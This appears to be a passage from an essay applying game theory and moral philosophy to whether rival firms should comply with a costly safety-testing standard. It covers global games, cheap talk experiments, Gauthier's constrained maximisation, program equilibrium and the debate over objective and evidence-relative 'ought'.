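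A firm whose estimate is below −1 defects. A firm whose estimate is −1 knows that its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, so it must expect at least a 50% chance that the rival defects. At those odds, complying does worse on average than defecting. The same is true for a firm with a slightly higher estimate, so the boundary between defecting and complying moves up. A firm at the new boundary again thinks its rival is as likely to be below it as above it. The boundary keeps moving up until it reaches 0.5, where complying is equally likely to gain 1.5 or lose 1.5. Reasoning down from the firms above 2, which always comply, leads to the same point.

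Firms therefore comply only when their estimates are above 0.5. In the standing example both estimates are close to 0, so both firms defect, even though each may be almost certain that the game is an assurance game and that the other thinks so too. They defect because a firm at the boundary is only 50% sure that its rival will comply, and a firm with a threshold of two thirds needs to be surer than that.

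Morris and Shin show that the same method works for a very large number of players. Each should act as if every proportion of compliers, from none to all, were equally likely. This makes compliance much harder to justify for the firm with five rivals, all of whom must comply. A firm at the boundary thinks its own estimate is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it sees only a one in six chance that all five rivals' estimates are higher. The firms would comply only if the threshold were below 17%.

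The conclusion depends on how the firms get their information. Morris and Shin observe that a public announcement can affect behaviour more than its contents seem to justify, because everyone who hears it learns what the others have heard. Baliga and Sjöström report later work in which a sufficiently precise public signal makes several equilibria possible again. A published estimate of testing costs could therefore make joint compliance possible again, whereas giving each firm a better private estimate would not. Pauzner and co-authors found that with more players and more choices there is still a single outcome when the errors are tiny, but that it may depend on fine details of the errors, which nobody is likely to know for a real industry.

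### How a few defectors can make everyone defect

In a global game, the players' payoffs vary together. Baliga and Sjöström consider two countries whose costs of building new weapons are independent. Each country knows only its own cost, c, and must decide whether to build without knowing the other's decision. If neither builds, each gets 0. A country that refrains while the other builds loses d, and a country that builds alone gains a small advantage, μ, less the cost c. Since c is always less than d, a country does better to build if its rival builds. A country whose c is below μ will build whatever its rival does, but any other country prefers to refrain if its rival refrains.

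If the other country will build with probability q, building is the better choice when c is less than (1 − q)μ + qd. Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, so that 5% of countries are committed to building. If only they build, q is 5%, and building is better for every country with a cost below 0.88, which is 11% of countries. When q is 11%, building is better for 18%. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally all countries. The only equilibrium is an arms race, even though 95% of countries would prefer not to build if they were sure the other would not.

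Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens, however small μ is, if the distribution of costs meets what they call the *multiplier condition*. This condition requires that, for every cost c, d times the share of countries with a cost below c is at least c. An even spread of costs always meets it, as does any distribution in which low costs are more common than high ones.

Even countries with a very low threshold join the arms race. A country whose cost is 8 has little to gain by building. By the confidence formula, it should refrain if there is even a 21% chance that the other will. Refraining would be risk dominant between two such countries, and a global game between them would end in peace. But neither knows that the other is similar, and by the last round of the calculation the chance that the other will refrain has fallen below 21%.

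The result requires countries at every level of cost. Suppose 5% of countries have costs below 0.4 but almost all the others have costs between 4 and 8. The first step still makes building attractive to countries with costs up to 0.88, but hardly any countries have costs between 0.4 and 0.88, so the process stops and most countries can refrain from building. The process also stops in Andrew Kydd's earlier model, for much the same reason. As Baliga and Sjöström describe it, his model has only greedy states and states that seek security, and if greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm.

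Distrust must also run both ways. Baliga and Sjöström show that the contagion cannot occur if one side's preferences are common knowledge. In the example with costs spread evenly, if everyone knew that one country's cost was above 0.88, that country could safely refrain, and so could any opponent that was not committed to building. A firm might therefore calm its rivals by showing that it has little to gain from cheating, even if it cannot show them its laboratory. That could be easier when the gain depends on something visible, such as how much spare production capacity the firm has. (Baliga and Sjöström also find that mere announcements can sometimes prevent the arms race.)

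They cite the common view that distrust, more than any wish for war, drove the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Their model shows how distrust could have caused the race between rational governments. It cannot show that distrust did cause it, because a large μ would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both fleets would also have grown.

### Unravelling in Hobbes's state of nature

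In *Unravelling into war*, Schaefer and Sohn (2021) use similar reasoning to improve on earlier models of Hobbes. They distinguish the resources people receive from how much people value the result. Measured in resources, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while his partner gets nothing. But most people dislike having more or less than the other person, so the value they place on a result is the resources they receive minus α times the difference between the two shares, where α measures their modesty.

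A lone defector therefore values his result at 3 − 3α. If α is below one third, this is more than the 2 he would get from mutual cooperation, so he always defects. If α is higher, he prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, as a firm does when accepting the standard lowers its T. But modesty also makes him resent being the only one to cooperate, so S falls too. In this model, P − S is always greater than R − T by 2, so even the most modest person must be more than 50% sure that his partner will cooperate before he prefers to cooperate himself.

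Schaefer and Sohn spread α evenly between 0.2 and 1. One person in six has an α below one third and defects, so at most 83% can cooperate. Anyone whose α is below 0.5 needs to be more than 83% sure, so those people defect too, leaving at most 62.5%. Even the most modest person, whose α is 1, needs to be two-thirds sure, like a firm in the standing example, so everyone defects. This follows from what each person can work out about the others, even if nobody ever meets a defector.

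Schaefer and Sohn think their model is closer to Hobbes than those of Chung and Vanderschraaf. They argue that Chung's model requires either a substantial share of dominators or people who value their lives almost without limit, while Vanderschraaf's requires at least a few dominators. In their own model, the people who start the unravelling need only care a little too much about resources, and need not enjoy conquest. Schaefer and Sohn concede that if "dominator" means anyone who always defects, their model requires dominators too. That broader meaning is the relevant one for a firm, because it loses the same market whatever its rival's motive for cheating.

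Schaefer and Sohn also prove that, as long as modesty is spread evenly up to 1, any share of unconditional defectors, however small, leads to complete defection. This result depends on the distribution. Suppose α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 2 instead. About 7% of people always defect, and fear of them leads some others to defect, but the process stops with five sixths still cooperating. These cooperators have an α of at least 0.5, so a five in six chance that others will cooperate is enough for them to do the same. Schaefer and Sohn accept that some cooperation can survive in a more altruistic population. So a few firms that always break the standard need not end compliance in a trade where most members care a great deal about it.

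### Do real actors reason this way?

These arguments make strong assumptions about what people know. Schaefer and Sohn assume common knowledge of rationality, and all the models of contagion assume that everyone knows the proportion of each kind of player. A manager who is unsure of both may think only one or two steps ahead. In the trade with 15% cheats and 20% fragile firms, an ordinary firm that stopped after the first step would expect 85% compliance and run its tests. That would work out well if the fragile firms also ran their tests despite the cheats. But a fragile firm that takes the same single step also expects 85% compliance, which is too low for it, so it defects. The ordinary firm then faces a 35% chance of defection, which is slightly too high to justify running its tests.

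Laboratory experiments give some idea of what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects. They calculated the highest probability of defection at which complying is still the best reply, which is 1 minus the confidence threshold, or one third in the standing example. More people complied when this maximum was higher, and the relationship became stronger with practice.

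Subjects were also more likely to comply when complying was risk dominant, but risk dominance did not determine the outcome. In treatments where complying remained the better choice up to some chance of defection between 10% and 50%, the compliance rate in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. In some sessions everyone complied even though defecting was risk dominant. A threshold of two thirds therefore makes compliance harder but does not rule it out. However, the experiments test the threshold better than they test contagion, because the subjects knew the payoffs. They could doubt what the others would do, but they had no reason to suspect that some of the others were playing for a T of 6.

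Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which subjects played sixteen such games at once. In games where complying remained the better choice under moderate doubt about others' compliance, fewer people complied than in earlier experiments, where subjects played one game at a time. They conclude that behaviour may depend on the setting as well as the payoffs. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) proposes another criterion, in which players compare how strongly each option stands out. The payoff table alone is a poor basis for predicting what two particular firms will do.

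People who learn from experience may not follow the chain of reasoning at all. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds that players who learn culturally settle on cooperation more often than players who form beliefs from their own experience. Cultural learning could help an industry whose firms copy one another's practices, provided they start with good ones.

The contagion models also assume that a player who expects defection is more inclined to defect. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* contrasts this with games of *chicken*, in which a player is more inclined to attack if he expects the other to back down. Two firms whose T is 6 would be playing chicken if joint defection (P) were worse for each of them than complying alone (S), perhaps because two untested products would destroy public confidence in the trade. A firm that expected its rival to skip the tests would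 then have reason to run its own. Fear that the rival would defect would no longer spread defection, though each firm might now try to leave the testing to the other.

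## Does it help to say "I will if you will"?

Suppose two firms doubt each other, and before either decides whether to run the tests, one tells the other, "I will if you will." Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and nobody can enforce or check it. In the standing example, where R = 4, T = 3, P = 0 and S = −2, both firms prefer joint compliance and neither would have a reason to abandon it, so a single exchange of promises might seem to be enough.

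The game theorist Robert Aumann argued otherwise in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Suppose a firm that keeps its promise gets 4 if its rival complies and −2 if the rival defects, while a firm that breaks its promise gets 3 if its rival complies and 0 if the rival defects. In both cases the firm does better if its rival complies, so it will make the same promise whatever it plans to do, and a rival that understands this learns nothing from the promise. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to cooperate in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do".

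The argument works only if T is higher than P. Rousseau's hunter gets his hare whether or not the others stay at their posts, so his T and P are equal and he would gain nothing by falsely promising to stay. Under Taylor's ranking, where T is lower than P, a defector would lose by persuading others to comply. Commercial rivals face the hardest version of the problem because their T is higher than their P, so each would gain by making a false promise that persuades the others to comply.

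### When is a promise credible?

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties of a promise. A promise is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects to be believed then has a reason to keep it. A promise from a firm whose T is 6 has neither property. A promise from a firm whose T is 3 is self-committing, because a firm that expects its rival to believe the promise also expects the rival to comply, and its best reply is to comply too. But the promise is not self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave.

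Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force, but they suspect that talk will still do a lot to get the hunters to hunt the stag. Charness quotes an earlier remark by Farrell that helps explain why. Farrell finds Aumann's criticism compelling if the speaker has already chosen when he makes the promise. If the speaker promises first and chooses afterwards, Farrell thinks the case is less clear, because the speaker's choice may depend on whether he thinks the listener believed him.

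Charness points out that both views are consistent. A firm will defect if it expects its rival to dismiss its promise and comply if it expects the rival to believe it, so the rival is right in either case. Game theory alone cannot settle which will happen, since players can always ignore one another's words without being irrational. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language instead start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

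They also observe that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, which would make a promise some evidence that a rival will comply. Suppose a firm is 50% sure that its rival will comply, and that every rival that means to comply promises to. If half the rivals that mean to defect refuse to lie, a promise raises the firm's confidence to two thirds, which is exactly the confidence threshold. If only a third refuse to lie, a promise raises it to 60%, and the firm should still defect.

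### Do people keep such promises?

Without messages, people often fail to cooperate when the threshold is this high. When Dal Bó and colleagues had subjects play sixteen games at once, one game had a threshold of two thirds, and the share of subjects who complied in that game fell from 44% in the first round to 10% in the fifteenth. Other subjects were paid in lottery chances, a method meant to make them indifferent to risk, and behaved in much the same way. This suggests that a general dislike of gambling did not hold people back.

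Charness tested whether a promise helps. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds with anonymous partners who changed each round. In each pair, one student marked on a slip of paper which option he intended to play, the other read the slip, and then both chose. Charness used three payoff tables, all open to Aumann's objection. Their thresholds ranged from two thirds in the mildest, as in the standing example, to seven eighths in the harshest.

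Senders promised to comply 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises. Receivers who read a promise complied just as often. Both students complied in 86% of pairs, compared with 16% without messages. With the mildest table, both complied in 84% of pairs with messages and 21% without. Aumann's claim that such promises carry no information is false of these students.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, obtained results much closer to Aumann's prediction. Their 160 students in Manchester played ten rounds on computers, each against a different opponent. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions before choosing. One game resembled Rousseau's story, in that a defector got the same payoff whatever the other player did. When both players promised to comply, both did so in 137 of 148 cases. In the other game, a defector did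 better if the other player complied, as in the firms' game. Players promised to comply about as often as in the first game, but when both promised, both complied in only 32 of 130 cases.

Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, compared one-way and two-way messages with 136 people recruited online in the United States. She also tested a game in which only one of the two players gained from joint compliance. The table shows how often both players complied in each experiment. The one-way figures for both Manchester payoff tables come from Charness, who reran them with one-way messages.

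| Payoffs | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness's three tables | 16% | 86% | not tested |
| Clark and colleagues: defector gains if the other complies | 5.5% | 84% | 18.5% |
| Clark and colleagues: defector gets the same either way | 2% | 72% | 70% |
| Agranov: both gain from joint compliance | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov: only one gains | 2% | 27% | 28% |

When a defector gains from the other's compliance, promises work much better if only one player makes them, though it is not clear why. In Agranov's two-way game, both players promised to comply in only 62% of pairs, and people generally complied only if both had promised, so mixed messages account for most of the failures. In Manchester, though, most of the players who promised to comply and then defected had received a promise in return. Charness suggests that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret,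 and that students may have taken a handwritten promise more seriously than one on a screen. Agranov's results count against the second explanation, since her one-way messages were also sent by computer and worked as well as Charness's. The two firms may do better if one commits publicly and the other follows than if both issue statements on the same day.

Agranov's last game suggests that rivals may be less likely to propose a standard that would benefit them unequally. People mostly did what the messages proposed, but they proposed joint compliance much less often when only one player stood to gain. In the one-way version, 92% of messages proposed it when both players stood to gain, compared with fewer than half when only one did. If careful testing would favour the firm with the larger laboratory, the smaller firm may never promise to do it, and even the larger one may hesitate to ask.

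Talk can also help people cooperate when they don't yet know a game's payoffs. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, Hallers-Haalboom, de Jaegher and colleagues (2025) had 127 pairs play forty rounds of a game whose payoffs they had to work out as they played. Joint cooperation increased over the rounds only among pairs who could communicate.

### Promises from firms that have already decided

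To test Farrell's point about timing, Charness had senders choose before they wrote their messages, and receivers knew this. Senders still promised to comply 82% of the time, but had complied in only 57% of those cases. Both players complied in 38% of pairs. Results varied widely between the groups of six who played among themselves. Two groups complied almost always, two soon defected almost always, and two remained mixed.

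This matters for the firms because a company often issues its statement after making its decision. A firm that says "We will test if you do" can still respond to its rival's trust. But if a firm cancelled its tests in the spring and now says "We are committed to thorough testing", its statement can no longer influence whether it tests. The listener usually can't tell whether the firm has already decided.

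The listener also can't tell whether the speaker's T is 3 or 6. Charness also had students play a prisoner's dilemma with one-way messages. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only 7 of 71 promises, and receivers rarely believed them. Unlike the two firms, Charness's students could see the payoffs, so they knew whether they were in an assurance game or a dilemma.

For a rough estimate of how much difference this makes, suppose rivals whose T is 3 make and keep promises as often as Charness's assurance-game senders did, and rivals whose T is 6 behave like his senders in the dilemma. If the two kinds are equally common, a firm that hears a promise should put the chance of compliance at 56%, which is below its threshold. It would need to be about 63% sure that its rival accepted the standard for a promise to be enough. The real requirement may be stricter, because sincere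 firms would probably keep fewer promises if they weren't sure that their rivals were sincere. So promises can help firms that already trust each other's motives, but they do little to establish that trust.

The words "if you will" also contain a threat to defect if the other side does. In the standing example, this threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to defection. But *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment with human and AI opponents, found that players honoured 94–98% of promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. A rival that expected such leniency might be more tempted to cheat.

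### Dispositions that others can see

If words are too easy to fake, a firm could look for signs of what its rival is preparing to do. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) models hunters who prepare either rabbit nets or stag-hunting gear and then inspect each other's equipment from a distance. A hunter who sees a mismatch can scare away all the game by making noise, so both have to start again. When inspection is precise and the hunters lose little by starting again, the equilibrium in which both hunt rabbits does not survive small random mistakes. A firm could similarly check whether its rival has hired toxicologists, but it would also need to be able to call off its own tests without losing much if the rival hadn't.

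David Gauthier goes further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by asking what would happen if people could partly see one another's dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always chooses whatever serves his interests best, given what he expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* is disposed to cooperate with people he expects to cooperate, even when he could gain by cheating them, and to defect against everyone else. *Assuring Cooperation* describes this as an internal solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Hobbes's sovereign makes it in people's interest to cooperate by threatening them, whereas Gauthier wants to show that rational people would change how they make decisions without such threats.

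A constrained maximiser also needs less confidence in others. Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates when he expects to do better by it than he would if everyone defected. In both payoff tables, complying yields 6p − 2 on average, where p is the probability that the rival complies, and joint defection yields 0. A constrained firm therefore complies when it is more than one-third sure of its rival, even if its T is 6. That is half the threshold for an ordinary firm whose T is 3.

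A straightforward maximiser would do better by pretending to be constrained if dispositions were hidden, but if everyone could see them, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them. Gauthier assumes that real people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but without certainty. Whether it is better to be constrained then depends on how accurate those judgements are.

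Suppose every firm in a trade has a T of 6, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and meets one other firm at random. Let r be the share of firms that are constrained. When two constrained firms meet, they recognise each other with probability m and get 4 each. Otherwise both defect and get 0. When a constrained firm meets a straightforward one, the straightforward firm deceives it with probability e, so the constrained firm gets −2 and the other gets 6. Otherwise both again get 0. The average payoffs are:

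- constrained firm: 4rm − 2(1 − r)e
- straightforward firm: 6re

Constraint pays when the first is larger. Rearranging gives a condition on the ratio of mutual recognition to exploitation:

m/e > 1.5 + 0.5(1 − r)/r

If half the firms are constrained, two constrained firms must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as a constrained firm is to be exploited by a straightforward one. If only one firm in ten is constrained, they must be more than six times as likely. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is:

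m/e > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − r)/r] × (P − S)/(R − P)

Gauthier illustrates the condition with T = 1, R = 2/3, P = 1/3 and S = 0, which simplifies the right-hand side to (r + 1)/r. The ratio must therefore exceed 3 when r is one half and 11 when r is one tenth. In an example with an evenly divided population, constrained maximisers cooperate successfully in two thirds of their meetings with one another and avoid exploitation in four fifths of their meetings with straightforward maximisers. The ratio is then 3.33, just high enough for constrained maximisers to do better, with an average payoff of 0.411 compared with 0.4 for straightforward maximisers.

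Constraint is therefore worthwhile only if enough others have already adopted it. With the firms' payoffs and a ratio of 3, more than a quarter of the trade must be constrained. Below that share, a firm does better to remain straightforward. This supports the claim in *Assuring Cooperation* that practical solutions to a prisoner's dilemma lead to assurance games. A firm convinced by Gauthier's argument would still have to consider how many of its rivals were convinced too.

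### Is it cheaper to look cooperative?

One objection is that a firm can look constrained without being constrained. Hiring a few toxicologists and publishing a code of conduct costs less than running a year of tests. If straightforward firms learned to imitate constrained ones perfectly, constrained firms would trust both kinds equally often, and the ratio of recognition to exploitation would fall to 1. But in the firms' dilemma, constraint is a mistake whenever the ratio is 1.5 or lower, however many firms are constrained. Perfect imitation would make constraint a mistake in every other prisoner's dilemma too, because a ratio of 1 is too low whenever T is higher than R.

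Gauthier answers that constrained maximisers have good reason to become better at detecting insincerity. If they are exploited because they neglected this ability, he blames the neglect rather than the constraint. He also argues that better detection favours them overall. Straightforward maximisers gain from spotting potential victims more easily, but lose as those victims get better at spotting them. Constrained maximisers also benefit from recognising one another more often, and nobody's gain offsets that benefit.

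This shows that constrained maximisers benefit if everyone gets better at reading other people, but not that detection will improve faster than disguise. A straightforward maximiser has just as strong a reason to improve his disguise. Gauthier's assumption is fairly plausible for people who live close together and watch one another for years, but much less plausible for two firms with locked laboratories and professional press offices, unless the outward signs of constraint are too expensive for a cheat to copy.

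Even if the firms recognise each other perfectly, a constrained firm may still gain by skipping its tests. Suppose a constrained firm whose T is 6 has convinced its rival that it is constrained, and the rival has run its tests. The firm can now get 6 by skipping its own tests and only 4 by running them. It had a good reason to become constrained, which was to obtain its rival's cooperation, but it already has that cooperation. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Derek Parfit and others reply that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, as when someone facing a blackmailer would be safer if he could not respond sensibly to threats.

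Firms that accept the standard avoid this dispute, because complying is their best choice when a rival has complied. Such a firm already behaves like a constrained maximiser towards rivals whose compliance it is sure of. It only needs others to be able to see this, as Gauthier assumes they can, and to be able to see the same in them.

### When each side can read the other's decision rule

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) models complete visibility. A computer program chooses for each player, and it can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose the two firms are in the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 6, and each submits a program that complies if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

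The two programs match, so both firms comply and get 4. If one firm submits anything else, the other firm's program defects, and the first firm gets at most 0. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, so joint compliance is an equilibrium even though they play only once and nobody punishes them afterwards. In Gauthier's terms, the probability that cooperators recognise each other is 1, and the probability that a cheat passes for a cooperator is 0. The second objection to Gauthier no longer applies either, because a firm cannot change its mind after its program has passed the rival's check.

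The program also makes compliance safe in the assurance game. It complies only with an exact copy of itself, which will comply too, so the firm can never end up with −2. The firm doesn't have to be two-thirds sure that its rival will comply, or sure of anything else about it. Joint defection remains an equilibrium, since two programs that always defect are also best replies to each other. But a firm that submits the matching program loses nothing if its rival's program always defects.

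Exact matching is fragile, however, because two firms with the same policy would both defect if one had written "comply" and the other "cooperate". Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposes a program that bases its choice on the other program's behaviour. It complies outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. The small chance of complying outright prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever, but it also means that the program will occasionally comply when the other cheats.

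Either version requires each firm to know that the program it reads is the one that will make its rival's decision. A firm's managers could publish its rule in full and still ignore it when the tests became expensive. The rival would then need to verify how the firm makes its decisions, which may be no easier than checking what happens in its laboratory.

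## Does an actor that cannot check still have the reason, and can it act on it?

A firm that can neither trust its rival's promises nor inspect how its rival makes decisions can rely only on its own estimate. Suppose it puts the chance that its rival is testing at 50%. That is below the confidence threshold of two thirds, so the firm skips its own tests, but the rival was in fact testing. It seems natural to say that the firm had a reason to comply and missed it, and almost as natural to say that it had no such reason because it knew so little about its rival. The disagreement is partly about what it means to have a reason to comply "if the others do".

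### Four readings of a conditional reason

On the *matching* reading, the firm has a standing reason to do whatever its rival does, and lacks only the knowledge of which act that is. In the same way, a driver who lands in a foreign country at night has a reason to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, even before he finds out which side that is. Hobbes's duty in conscience is similar. In *On Arash Abizadeh*, Abizadeh finds in Hobbes a distinction between a reason to be disposed to follow the laws of nature and an obligation that others may hold someone to.

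If the firm only has a reason not to defect against a rival that complies, it can be certain of satisfying that reason by always running its tests. But if it has a reason to do whatever its rival does, neither running the tests nor skipping them is certain to satisfy that reason, because the firm cannot check what its rival is doing.

On the *existence* reading, the rival's compliance creates the firm's reason to comply. If the rival is secretly testing, the firm has that reason even if it doesn't know it, just as someone can have an inheritance she hasn't been told about. If the rival is secretly cheating, the firm has no reason to comply, however strongly it believes it has one.

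On the *outweighing* reading, the firm always has some reason to comply, because toxicity tests protect customers whether or not anyone else runs them, but the risk of losing its market is a stronger reason not to. If the rival is in fact complying, though, testing would pay better than skipping the tests, and the firm would not lose its market by testing. The reading therefore works only if a mere risk can count against an act even when the feared loss would not happen.

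On the *access* reading, the rival's compliance is a reason for the firm to comply, but it does not affect what the firm ought to do until the firm is in a position to know about it. Philosophers use the term *possessed reason* for a reason that someone is in a position to use.

| Reading | Rival secretly complies | Rival secretly defects |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Reason to match, which complying would satisfy | Same reason, which defecting would satisfy |
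| Existence | Reason to comply, unknown to the firm | No reason to comply |
| Outweighing | Reason to comply, weaker than the risk | Same |
| Access | Reason to comply that does not yet count | No reason to comply |

All four readings allow that a firm at 50% confidence may sensibly skip its tests, but they differ over what it should think afterwards. If it learns that its rival was testing, then it failed to do something it had reason to do, according to the matching and existence readings. On the access reading, it only has its future conduct to correct. On the outweighing reading, the firm had something to make up for even before it learned anything, because a reason still counts when a stronger one outweighs it. Someone who breaks a lunch appointment to take a neighbour to hospital should still ring to apologise. Similarly, a firm that skips its tests out of fear might still have to warn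 its customers.

The assurance game fits the matching reading best, because each side's best reply is to match the other. But a firm that accepts a testing standard presumably cares about people being poisoned as well as about its competitors, and the outweighing reading describes that concern better. A firm can have both reasons at once.

### Facts or evidence?

On either reading, the firm still has to decide what it ought to do. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, divides philosophers into two camps. *Objectivists*, such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that what people ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knows them. *Perspectivists*, such as H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, hold that it depends on what people believe or on the evidence they have. In Kiesewetter's opening example, a doctor has good evidence that one treatment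 will cure her patient and another will kill him, but in fact the first will kill him and the second will cure him. An objectivist thinks she ought to give the second treatment, even though all her evidence indicates that it is lethal.

An objectivist also thinks that the firm ought to have run its tests, because its rival was running them. Moore softened this kind of verdict by adding that when an act is probably the best one, people can be justified in thinking they ought to do it, even if they are wrong. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, reply with the case of a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Almost certainly no car is coming, so speeding through is almost certainly the best choice in light of all the facts, yet no one would be justified in saying that the driver ought to do it.

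The same is true of the firm on a smaller scale. At 60% confidence, complying is more likely than not to be the better choice, but it yields 1.6 on average while defecting yields 1.8. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Allan Gibbard's explanation that the objective "ought" conveys only how the options rank, while a choice under uncertainty also depends on how much better one option is than another. If the driver risked hitting a mud puddle instead of a car, he could reasonably speed up at the same odds.

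A sharper case against objectivism comes from an example that Kolodny and MacFarlane take from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or in shaft B, and the rescuers have no idea which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Block shaft A** | 10 saved | 0 saved |
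| **Block shaft B** | 0 saved | 10 saved |
| **Block neither** | 9 saved | 9 saved |

Nearly everyone agrees that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. That saves nine miners for certain, whereas blocking one shaft, with even odds of picking the right one, saves five on average. But the rescuers also know that blocking neither is not the best choice in light of all the facts, because blocking the right shaft would save all ten. Moore's reply does not cover this case, since it applies only to acts that are probably best, and blocking neither is certainly not the best act.

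Kiesewetter thinks objectivism has a worse problem than leaving the rescuers without guidance. He discusses a parallel case by Frank Jackson, in which a doctor can give a patient a safe drug that will relieve his minor skin complaint. She also has two other drugs, one that will cure him completely and one that will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. If the doctor is an objectivist, she believes she ought not to give the safe drug, because one of the others would be better. To be rational, she would then have to risk her patient's life to cure a minor skin complaint.

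Perspectivists can handle these cases, but they have trouble explaining advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." If "ought" refers to the rescuers' evidence, the adviser has said something false, because on that evidence they ought to block neither shaft. An obvious compromise is to give "ought" both an objective and a subjective sense. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the adviser and the rescuers would then be talking past each other, when they are plainly disagreeing. They also describe an adviser who knows how the water will flow but not where the miners are. This adviser recommends something that is best neither on all the facts nor on the rescuers' evidence, so the compromise would need a third sense of "ought", and further cases would require more senses.

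Kiesewetter defends perspectivism by attending closely to when an "ought" applies, since advice changes the evidence. This approach seems right for the firm. The firm ought to skip its tests before an informant inside the rival company telephones, and ought to run them after a credible call. It can learn from the call without having been wrong before it. However, this does not fully capture what the informant means if he says that the firm ought to have been testing for months.

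Kiesewetter also holds that what people ought to do depends on their evidence rather than their beliefs. Otherwise, they could escape a duty by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. If a firm's rival has published convincing laboratory records, and the firm would have read them if it had been reasoning properly, it could not excuse itself by leaving them unread.

### Why the condition does not come off

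The miners case also raises a problem about the logic of conditional reasons. The rescuers accept that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and that they ought to block B if the miners are in B. They know the miners are in one or the other. It seems to follow that either they ought to block A or they ought to block B, which contradicts the obvious conclusion that they ought to block neither.

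Kolodny and MacFarlane consider many solutions and end by rejecting *modus ponens*, the rule that lets people infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". On their account, what people ought to do depends on a body of information. Someone who considers what to do "if the miners are in A" temporarily adds that supposition to the information and concludes that it would be best to block A. But even if the miners are in A, the rescuers cannot conclude that they ought to block it, because their actual information does not include the miners' location. Once they learn where the miners are, the ordinary inference works again, which is why hardly anyone notices the exception.

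On this account, "if our rival complies, we ought to comply" and "our rival complies" can both be true while "we ought to comply" is false for a firm that doesn't know whether its rival complies. The firm can sincerely accept the conditional even though it cannot yet conclude that it ought to comply.

The logic remains controversial. Willer argues in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that a satisfactory solution can keep modus ponens. In *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, Caso (2025) builds another account on Kolodny and MacFarlane's observation that "ought" depends on information. For the firm, whether an unknown fact can settle what it ought to do matters much more than which rule of inference fails.

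### A half-measure

In the firms' original table, a firm can only comply or defect, so it has no option like leaving both shafts open. Suppose a firm can also run a shorter series of tests that catches most dangers and delays the product by only a few months.

| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies fully** | 4 | −2 |
| **Firm complies in part** | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| **Firm defects** | 3 | 0 |

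Partial compliance is never the best choice given what the rival actually does. Full compliance pays more if the rival complies, and defecting pays more if it defects. But the firm doesn't know whether the rival will comply. If p is the probability that it will, partial compliance yields 3.6p − 0.4(1 − p), or 4p − 0.4, on average. This is more than the 3p from defecting when p is above 40%, and more than the 6p − 2 from full compliance when p is below 80%. Between 40% and 80%, the firm should therefore choose partial compliance, even though it knows that one of the other two options would pay more.

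At 50% confidence, partial compliance yields 1.6 on average, slightly more than the 1.5 from defecting, so the firm from the beginning of this section should run the shorter tests instead of skipping its tests altogether. The third option gives the firm two thresholds instead of one. It now needs weaker evidence than before to comply partially, but stronger evidence to comply fully. At 70% confidence, it would have complied fully without the third option but should now run only the shorter tests. Whether the new option helps the standard therefore depends on how confident firms already are.

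A compromise programme exactly halfway between complying and defecting would not be worthwhile. It would yield 3.5 if the rival complied and −1 if it didn't, and would never do better than both of the original options. The shorter tests are worthwhile because they remove four fifths of the loss from complying alone and keep most of the benefit of complying together. Firms that want to make a standard easier to adopt could look for parts that protect the public well but expose a lone complier to little danger.

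Being able to run shorter tests also makes verification less valuable to the firm. At 50% confidence, perfect verification is worth 0.5 to a firm with only the two original options, but 0.4 to one that can also run the shorter tests. The calculation does not account for how the rival will interpret a shortened test. A rival that hears of it might see it as a first step toward full compliance or as an excuse for cheating.

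### Acting for the reason that others comply

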